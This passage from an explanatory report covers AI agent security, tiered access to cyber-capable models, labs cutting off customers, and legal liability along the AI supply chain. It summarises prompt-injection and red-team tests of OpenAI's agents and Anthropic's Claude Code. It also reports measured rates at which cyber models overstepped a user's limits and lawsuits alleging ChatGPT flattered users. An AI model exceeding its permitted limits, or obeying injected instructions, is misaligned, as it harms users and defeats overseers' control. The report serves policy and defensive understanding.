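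Users may also forget what they have connected, though Dots are too new for many people to have forgotten one. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents at its business customers and found that 76% of the enabled ones hadn't run for 60 days, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). The idle agents kept their access, and outsiders could still start about a quarter of them. Some may have been waiting for a quarterly task, and Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem.

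### The labs' reply

OpenAI says it tested dots for these attacks. In one test, it sent dots 50,000 emails, 16,600 of them malicious, over 100 runs, and none of the attacks worked. In another, an automated attacker kept improving a single email based on the dot's responses, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

These are good results, but after 100 runs without a success, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The attacks also came from a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models to resist prompt injection, and a criminal using different methods might succeed more often.

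OpenAI also hired people to attack dots by posing as colleagues and online services. They found some weaknesses, so OpenAI changed its confirmation rules. It says known vulnerabilities remain, but exploiting them usually takes a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques that span several products. It therefore considers the release appropriate. It has also added software that monitors Astra's use of tools for unwanted behaviour. In guidance on Lockdown Mode, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, OpenAI calls prompt injection "not currently a major risk" but warns that it could become a bigger one.

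Anthropic is more confident, at least about its coding tool. It hired Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in 72 scenarios that the company hadn't seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models in auto mode.

Willison hopes Anthropic is right but wants more independent confirmation. He has long argued that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The labs can fairly answer that people are a poor alternative, since many testers approved the dangerous command. But an attacker who finds a weakness in a popular assistant can use it against many people before the lab fixes it, while fooling one employee gives the attacker only that employee's access.

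## Who gets access and who loses it

A model that finds security flaws in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal break in. Labs try to serve the hospital and not the criminal through tiered access, which gives stronger capabilities or looser safeguards only to approved customers. Each lab has to decide which customers to approve and when to withdraw approval. Some of these companies are also the lab's competitors or largest customers, so outsiders may find it hard to tell what motivated a decision.

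### How OpenAI grants access through Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Since August 2026, its access programme has had two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI offers them on these terms:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Nobody needs to | Adults and organisations | Organisations, with a few exceptions |
| Main uses | Reviewing and fixing code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking fixes | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, to test them |
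| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a separate approval |

OpenAI introduced the tiers when many defenders were running into refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At OpenAI, refusals come from software that screens requests about hacking and from the model itself, which has learned to turn some of them down. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says Blue removed the screening for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the main model, but left the model's own refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber,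 a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0%. Blue therefore made almost no difference on these requests. It may help much more with the routine tasks it is meant for, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for them.

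An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible ChatGPT plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a hardware key, a small device needed to log in. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations fill in a form and verify their business through Persona, an identity-checking company, and OpenAI then does its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A large contract doesn't guarantee access. Among other things, OpenAI considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours a company that protects thousands of customers over a consultant with only a few.

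After approval, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular employees or API projects, and people who use it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may also have to switch it on themselves. A criminal who steals an ordinary employee's login therefore doesn't automatically get the looser safeguards.

Approval doesn't include zero data retention. A project that already has zero data retention generally needs Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated monitoring, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

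### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it is a version of GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated one level lower. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users, and OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks.

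OpenAI says it used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. At less than $1,300 per flaw, many software companies could afford to search their own products regularly, but a criminal gang could afford to search them too. IBTimes Australia notes that outsiders have verified little of what OpenAI reported so far.

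OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber for misuse and checks whether its behaviour matches what the user has permission to do. By default, API requests must come from network addresses that OpenAI has approved. The model also appears to stay within its instructions better than its predecessor. In tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI normally adds, GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But those tests measure how often the model oversteps an honest user's limits, not how well OpenAI would catch an approved customer who lies about owning the system under attack.

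### The honest people who are refused

Suppose three small hospitals hire a freelance security tester to try breaking into their systems. She can apply for Blue, but Red isn't normally open to individuals. If the August results still hold, Blue would help very little with her most advanced work. A criminal attacking the same hospitals could download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers make this complaint about Blue.

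How much the tester loses depends on how good the downloadable models are. If they are nearly as good as GPT-6 Cyber, she could use one instead, and OpenAI's restrictions would do little to stop the criminal. If GPT-6 Cyber is much better, the restrictions protect the hospitals more, but she also loses more.

Even a fairly accurate check can turn away many more honest people than criminals. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom ten are criminals, and the check rejects nine of the criminals and a tenth of the honest applicants. It turns away 99 honest people, or 11 for every criminal it rejects. That may still be worthwhile, because one criminal could do more damage than 11 defenders prevent. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many applicants it rejects, so outsiders can't tell what its ratio is.

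Outside developers also may not pass their customers' requests through Daybreak. A company that sells a security scanner, for example, may use Daybreak to protect its own systems but not to serve the scanner's users. This is a sensible default, because OpenAI has checked the company and knows nothing about its customers. It also means a developer can pass every check and still be unable to build the product it planned.

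OpenAI offers such companies a partner programme, which it expanded in August 2026 (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). According to OpenAI, a partner can put approved capabilities into its product, as long as it limits what customers can do and see, or it can run a service in which its own trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the results. The second option keeps a trained person between the model and the customer but requires the partner to employ more staff.

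Critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply for subsidised access. IBTimes Australia puts OpenAI's wider subsidy programme at $1 billion. As with the paid tiers, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says applicants may receive nothing.

### One model under two names

Anthropic kept the split between Fable and the less restricted Mythos when it released version 5.1. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block.

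The two names make clear which version a customer has bought. OpenAI lets an approved customer use the same model with standard safeguards most of the time and loosen them for a single request. This helps a company where one team tests defences and everyone else writes ordinary code, but it gives administrators more settings to get wrong. With either lab, a developer outside the trusted group must plan for refusals it can't turn off. For example, a tutoring product for computer security students might explain an attack in one lesson and refuse to discuss it in the next.

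### Weights that anyone can download

A lab that releases a model's weights can't offer tiers of access to that model. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. If it stopped distributing them, people would still have the copies they had downloaded. They can also train those copies further to remove the refusals.

The lab therefore has to judge before release how much harm the model could do if misused. OpenAI tried to estimate this by training gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks that it would normally refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues reported that the resulting model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI already considered safe enough to sell. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests. But it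 can cover only the training methods OpenAI knew at the time, and others may find better ones after release, when the model can no longer be withdrawn.

The same permanence is an advantage for an honest developer. A company that builds on gpt-oss doesn't have to worry that OpenAI will cut it off after a change of owner or a dispute over prices. This is a risk for companies that depend on a lab's API, and Windsurf was one of the first well-known examples.

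### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf makes a program for writing code with AI models, and many of its users preferred Claude. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for full access.

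Anthropic said it had limited computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. Two days after Mohan's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was more direct, saying at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then quickly regained full access to Claude. Anthropic may have had more capacity by then, but the timing suggests that it cared more about who would own Windsurf.

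This was a commercial decision, and Anthropic didn't present it as anything else. A company doesn't generally have to supply a competitor. But Windsurf's users, who had no part in the sale, had less than a week to adjust.

### Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the free AI agent whose skill registry attracted a malware campaign, can run on models from several labs. Some people connected it to a Claude subscription, which was much cheaper for heavy use than paying per token. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside tools that gained access by disguising their requests as coming from Claude Code, its own coding tool. In April, it gave customers about a day's notice that their subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw. They could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid API prices or bought extra usage.

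Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way such tools use the model, and that it was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API. This makes sense financially. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses model calls worth $300 at API prices. If those calls cost Anthropic 15% of the API price, as in the earlier estimate for 2026, it spends $45 and keeps $155. If the subscriber instead runs an agent day and night and uses $2,000 worth of calls, Anthropic spends $300 and loses $100. When its computers are full, it also turns away API customers who would have paid $2,000 for the same computing time.

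Anthropic also gave a technical reason. In January, one of its engineers said that tools imitating Claude Code produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data the real program sends, which made problems hard to investigate. Missing data can also make misuse harder to notice, although Anthropic mainly talked about helping customers with usage limits and mistaken bans.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product and then shutting out open-source tools. Even if Anthropic acted only because of limited capacity, it gained an advantage, because people could use their subscriptions in its own agents but had to pay extra to use OpenClaw. Limiting heavy use in any tool would have dealt with the cost more evenly, but it would also have annoyed Claude Code's heaviest users.

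### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, and SpaceX had already taken over xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the end date.

The main reason OpenAI gave in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned distillation. OpenAI also said that the growing abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which was about to come out, gave the company a new level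 of responsibility for how customers used the model.

The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. During that time Cursor would keep the existing models but receive no new ones.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so the loss would have been limited. Engadget reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor.

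OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned 12 November cutoff without naming a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the agreement to technical progress by the two companies and stronger protections on the use of its models and their answers.

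OpenAI hasn't said what those protections are, and neither company has disclosed the price, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about the companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing. SpaceX may have wanted to protect the value of its purchase, and may also hope to rent computers to OpenAI.

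### Telling safety from rivalry

| Customer | Notice | Reason the lab gave | Competitive interest | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Under five days | Limited capacity, then the expected sale to OpenAI | A competing lab would have owned it | Connect their own Claude API keys |
| OpenClaw users | About a day | Limited capacity and unusual use | Anthropic sells its own agents | Pay API prices or buy extra usage |
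| Cursor | 76 days, later extended | Doubt that SpaceX would follow the terms | SpaceX owns a lab, and OpenAI sells Codex | Connect their own OpenAI API keys or go through a cloud company |

A lab can cut off access to stop a dangerous customer or to weaken a competitor. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, nobody had reason to suspect a commercial motive, because OpenAI didn't compete with FoloToy in selling teddy bears. With Cursor, even OpenAI's managers might struggle to say whether safety or competition worried them more. If SpaceX had trained Grok on Astra's answers, OpenAI would have lost part of its technical lead, and some of Astra's hacking ability might have ended up in a model without OpenAI's safeguards.

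It is easier to check whether the lab's action fits its stated reason. OpenAI withheld its future models from Cursor immediately but left the older ones in place for 76 days. That fits a safety concern quite well, because the newest models were the most capable. The exception for users' own API keys fits less well, because the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled, even though OpenAI would have had a direct contract with each developer.

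The new agreement can support either view. If SpaceX accepted protections it had refused in August, the threat to leave made Astra safer. If the protections are weak, OpenAI may have decided that it wanted the business. Publishing the agreement's safety terms would help outsiders judge, and the companies could do so without revealing the price.

A lab could also announce in advance how it will treat customers that change owners. If Anthropic had said in 2024 that it might stop selling Claude to any company bought by a competing lab, Windsurf and its users could have prepared. Such a rule would still have protected Anthropic's business, and Anthropic would not have needed to explain the cutoff as a shortage of capacity.

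### Customers that are hard to lose

Two unnamed customers reportedly brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's roughly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each on average. Suspending a customer of that size for one month would cost about $46 million in sales, whereas suspending a toy company costs a lab almost nothing.

The large customer can also do more harm, because more people use its product. For safety, a lab should be at least as ready to act against it as against a small one. But the lab's finance department, its investors and many of the customer's users will want the service to continue. The customer would probably move to another lab rather than shut down, as Brown's offer to Cursor suggests. The first lab would then lose the revenue and its ability to monitor the product.

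The 2025 figure may be out of date. Anthropic's revenue grew very fast in 2026, so the two customers' share of it may have fallen even if their spending grew. Anthropic's first annual report should give a newer figure, because US accounting rules require listed companies to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, though they don't have to name the customer. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure.

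A customer can also have power over a lab because it supplies the lab. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centres, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Clubic. If Anthropic found that Grok Build was breaking its rules, it would have to confront SpaceX, whose computers it depends on.

A small start-up that relies on one lab for all its answers may go out of business within weeks of a mistaken suspension, while the lab would barely notice. Cursor could negotiate partly because it offered many models and relied on OpenAI for only a small share of its traffic.

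### When the lab sells the same product

All three cases involved products that compete with the lab's own. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and companies that make coding tools are among the labs' most important customers. Research on older platforms suggests that platform owners often compete with outside companies in markets where those companies do well.

Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied Amazon, which runs a marketplace for other sellers and also sells products itself. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), they followed more than 160,000 products that only outside sellers offered at first. Over ten months, Amazon began selling about 3% of them. It was more likely to choose popular, well-rated products and less likely to choose ones that took the seller a lot of effort to develop. Shoppers benefited from cheaper shipping, and the affected products sold more. But small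 sellers whose products Amazon took up seemed less willing to expand on the marketplace afterwards.

The threat of competition from a platform owner can affect developers before the owner sells anything. In *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019), Wen Wen and Feng Zhu studied Android app developers who had reason to expect Google to enter their part of the market. The developers put less work into the threatened apps, raised the prices of those apps, and moved some of their effort to new apps and to others that Google didn't threaten. Wen and Zhu point out that this shift can be useful when many apps already do similar things.

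Competition from a platform's owner doesn't always discourage developers. Jens Foerderer and colleagues found that after Google released Google Photos in 2015, makers of other Android photo apps updated them more than similar developers elsewhere did. They attribute this largely to users becoming more interested in photo apps in general. An AI lab that launches a spreadsheet could similarly make people want AI in spreadsheets, and some of them might then buy a better one from another developer.

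Developers who build on a lab's models could be either safer or more exposed than Amazon's sellers. A lab earns money from every model call a developer buys, so it loses some sales if it drives the developer out of business. But a developer's product may behave differently on another lab's model, while Amazon's sellers can sell the same products elsewhere.

The Amazon and Android studies suggest that developers who expect a lab to cut off their access or copy their product may put less effort into features that work only with that lab. They may also tell the lab less about their plans and users, so it would have less information for spotting misuse. A lab that cuts off competitors too readily could therefore make its own safety work harder.

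### Notice, reasons and appeals

Long notice suits a dispute about ownership or price because it gives developers time to test another model and their users time to finish projects that depend on the old one. For similar reasons, a 2019 EU regulation generally required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before closing their accounts, with exceptions for cases such as repeated violations.

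Advance notice is dangerous if the lab suspects an attack. During its alleged extraction campaign, MiniMax adapted to a new Claude model within a day, and with 76 days' warning it could have collected far more. A lab that suspects an attack needs to stop the traffic before explaining why.

OpenAI's handling of Cursor suggests a middle course of withholding the riskiest capability immediately and leaving the rest running. The same could work for Daybreak. If OpenAI began to doubt an approved company, it could cut off the company's access to GPT-6 Cyber the same day and let the company keep GPT-6 Sol with standard safeguards. The company's defenders would lose their best tool, but its other work could continue.

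Published criteria help honest developers predict these decisions, but criteria that are too specific also help dishonest developers avoid detection. For example, a lab can safely announce that it will suspend a customer for selling Daybreak access to outsiders without revealing how many suspicious requests will trigger an investigation.

Appeals are weaker. When Daybreak blocks a clearly defensive request, OpenAI tells the customer to contact its support team, so OpenAI reviews its own decision. An outside reviewer would be more credible when the lab competes with the customer. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It lets social media users take disputes over removed posts to certified outside bodies, though their decisions are not binding. A reviewer of AI access decisions would need to see confidential logs and understand the technical evidence, which would make each case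 slower and more expensive.

Labs could keep the cost of outside appeals down by offering them only to business customers that compete with the lab or would lose most of their income if suspended. The lab could still suspend such a customer at once, but would have to give an independent reviewer its reasons within, say, two weeks. If the evidence was poor, the reviewer could say so publicly, even without the power to restore access. A mistaken suspension could still ruin a small company in those two weeks, so the lab should have to restore service automatically if it misses the deadline, unless it can show a risk of serious harm.

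## Who is legally responsible along the chain

Suppose the study app recommends a chemistry experiment that releases chlorine gas, and a 15-year-old who tries it at home injures his lungs. The developer sold the app to teenagers, using a model that OpenAI made and Amazon resold. The boy found the app in ChatGPT's directory, so OpenAI has a second role as the directory's owner. His family will want compensation, and a regulator will want to prevent more injuries. Separate laws deal with these aims, and they can hold different companies responsible.

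| Role | EU AI Act | EU product liability | US lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Duties for the model | Liable if the model is a defective component | Possible, especially if the lab helped build the product |
| Developer | Duties for the app | Liable if the app is defective | The most likely defendant |
| Cloud reseller | Few duties for resale alone | Mainly if it imported the model or can't name its supplier | Possible if it did more than provide an ordinary service |
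| Directory owner | Few duties for listing alone | Mainly if it made the app look like its own | Section 230 may block the claim |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act separates a general-purpose model from the systems that companies build with it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the lab keeps the duties for the model, while the developer takes on the duties for its system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A directory owner that only lists an app doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

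Article 53 requires the lab to give developers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, the products it suits, its usage policy, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex doesn't specifically require the lab to report how often the model gives children dangerous advice, although the general duty to explain limitations might cover that.

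The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a lab to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money would go to the boy's family.

The Act's heaviest duties for apps apply to high-risk uses, such as grading students for a school. Helping a teenager revise at home probably isn't high-risk. A developer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a grading system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Under changes made in July 2026, the assistant's original provider must then supply technical documents, explain known failures and give the developer access for testing.

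The original provider can avoid all this by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lab could do that with a sentence in its usage policy. But another paragraph of Article 25 has no such exception. It requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and help it will provide. That paragraph exempts some free open-source tools, but not general-purpose models.

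CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real chains are often more complicated than the Act's list of roles. A grading app might call OpenAI's model through Amazon and use another company's tool to check the maths. If the app gave a wrong grade, each supplier could know about a different cause.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives developers and labs more time to work this out. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

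### When a developer becomes a model provider

A developer that fine-tunes a model, by training it further on its own examples, could in principle take on a lab's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original amount, it uses a fixed threshold, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives as a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models in the Act's top risk category.

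Suppose the study app's maker trains a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 10 million tokens of exam questions. A common way to estimate the computation used in training is to multiply the parameters by the tokens and then by six, which gives 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The fixed threshold is more than 500,000 times that number.

Even a developer that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original lab may also have to comply.

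The computing threshold protects small developers from paperwork meant for labs. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger, because a little extra training can remove a model's refusals. Slaughter and May describe the threshold as indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a small but dangerous modification counts, although its own FAQ would make that argument harder.

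### Compensation in Europe

The family's best route to compensation may be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, which was unclear under the 1985 rules it replaces. The family has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless.

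The family can claim against the app's developer and, if the model was a defective component, against OpenAI. If both are liable, the family can collect the full amount from either, and the companies can then argue over how to share it. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It may also presume a defect or causation when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, if the family shows it is likely.

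Amazon is less exposed to liability. It would be liable if it counted as the importer of a defective model made outside the EU, or if the family asked who supplied the model and Amazon didn't answer within a month. OpenAI, as the directory's owner, has a similar duty to identify a supplier if consumers buy through the directory and could reasonably think that OpenAI provides or controls the app. Consumers can more easily make that mistake when an app answers inside a ChatGPT conversation than when a shop displays another company's product.

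The companies could reply that the experiment was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it printed dangerous advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin. The family could answer that software wrote the experiment for one user and that its safety filter failed. Courts will have to decide whether the case is more like one about a newspaper's advice or one about faulty software.

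The start date could also cause disputes. If the study app launched in October, the old rules apply to that version, but a large enough update after 9 December could count as a new product. AI products change often, so lawyers may argue at length over which version gave the advice.

### ChatGPT under Europe's platform laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry or find other people's content. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

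By January 2027, OpenAI has to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors, and submit to yearly outside audits. It must also give approved researchers access to data. Breaking these rules can cost up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

It is unclear how far the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers ChatGPT beyond search. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service". OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) refers only to "ChatGPT search". Stan's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) explains that a question about who is standing in an election should fall under the rules, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen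 and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

Stan also points out that calling ChatGPT a platform would have raised the question of safe harbour, the legal protection for companies that host other people's content. It would be odd to apply that protection to an answer that OpenAI's model generated. An app listing, however, is the developer's content, so OpenAI has a stronger claim to protection for its app directory than for ChatGPT's answers.

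The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition instead. It stops large "gatekeepers" from favouring their own products in rankings or using business customers' private data to compete with them. Both protections might help Notion, now that ChatGPT has its own documents. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed seven gatekeepers in April. OpenAI wasn't among them, and the Commission doesn't appear to have added it since.

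CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025) considers several categories in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) that AI agents might fit, including search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. In its *DMA Review*, the European Commission says it will examine whether some AI services are virtual assistants. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a virtual assistant as an intermediary that connects users to other services. A plain chatbot doesn't fit that description well, but ChatGPT fits it better with every app it adds, so OpenAI's platform strategy makes regulation under the DMA more likely.

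Vermeulen and Lemoine say the search designation also makes gatekeeper status less far-fetched. That status may not come soon, because the DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only after three years above its user thresholds, and ChatGPT search launched in October 2024. The Commission can act earlier after an investigation. It is already investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for their cloud services, and designation could affect how they resell models.

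American competition law has had less effect so far. In September, a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by requiring it to use only Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The judge also refused to send the users' claims to private arbitration.

### American laws on frontier models

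The best-known state laws on frontier AI wouldn't help the boy's family. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers labs that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These labs must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

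The study app's mistake is far below that level. Under California's law, labs face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large labs and severe harm. Neither law requires a lab to check the ordinary products that developers build on its model, and neither lets an injured user sue under it.

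Two other state laws hold the company that offers the service responsible, whichever lab made the model. California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own.

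### The case against Character.AI and Google

The clearest US ruling on responsibility along the chain came from a lawsuit over Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that one of these claims treated Google as a component manufacturer. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to the legal blog AI Laws, Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing for it, and that building in Google's language model had made the chatbots seem human. Google told Law360 that it hadn't created, designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape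 Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concludes that cloud companies and model makers could face more such claims. But the judge considered Google's alleged help more than an ordinary business service, so the ruling may not apply to a lab that only sells access to its models. The companies settled in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, and no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

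US courts generally hold a component's maker responsible if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a defective product. If OpenAI sold the study app's maker ordinary API access, the boy's family would have to show that the model itself was defective. If OpenAI's engineers had helped design the tutor, the family could also argue that OpenAI took a substantial part in building the model into a defective product. This gives labs a reason not to help developers make their products safer, since helping may expose them to more legal risk than only selling access.

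Most other cases involve a lab's own assistant. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated at least nine Superior Court lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did not sufficiently test how ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users would affect their mental health and safety before releasing it. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October.

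OpenAI disputes the basic theory, arguing in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In another case, Google argued that product liability law doesn't suit a chatbot's changing answers (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). If courts accept these arguments, the family would probably have to prove carelessness. Otherwise, courts will still have to decide how to divide responsibility when the lab and the product's maker are different companies.

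### Whether Section 230 protects a lab

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't cover information the service helped create. OpenAI would find it hard to call the chlorine experiment someone else's information, because its model wrote the instructions. The company could argue that the idea came from the developer's and the boy's prompts. Appeals courts don't appear to have settled the question.

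A directory listing is closer to what Section 230 was meant for. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected Apple from claims by users who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app in its store. In 2022, however, a trial judge in California ruled that Section 230 protected the hosting of casino-style apps but not the processing of payments in them. A lab that bills customers for apps and takes a commission may therefore be easier to sue than one that lists them for free.

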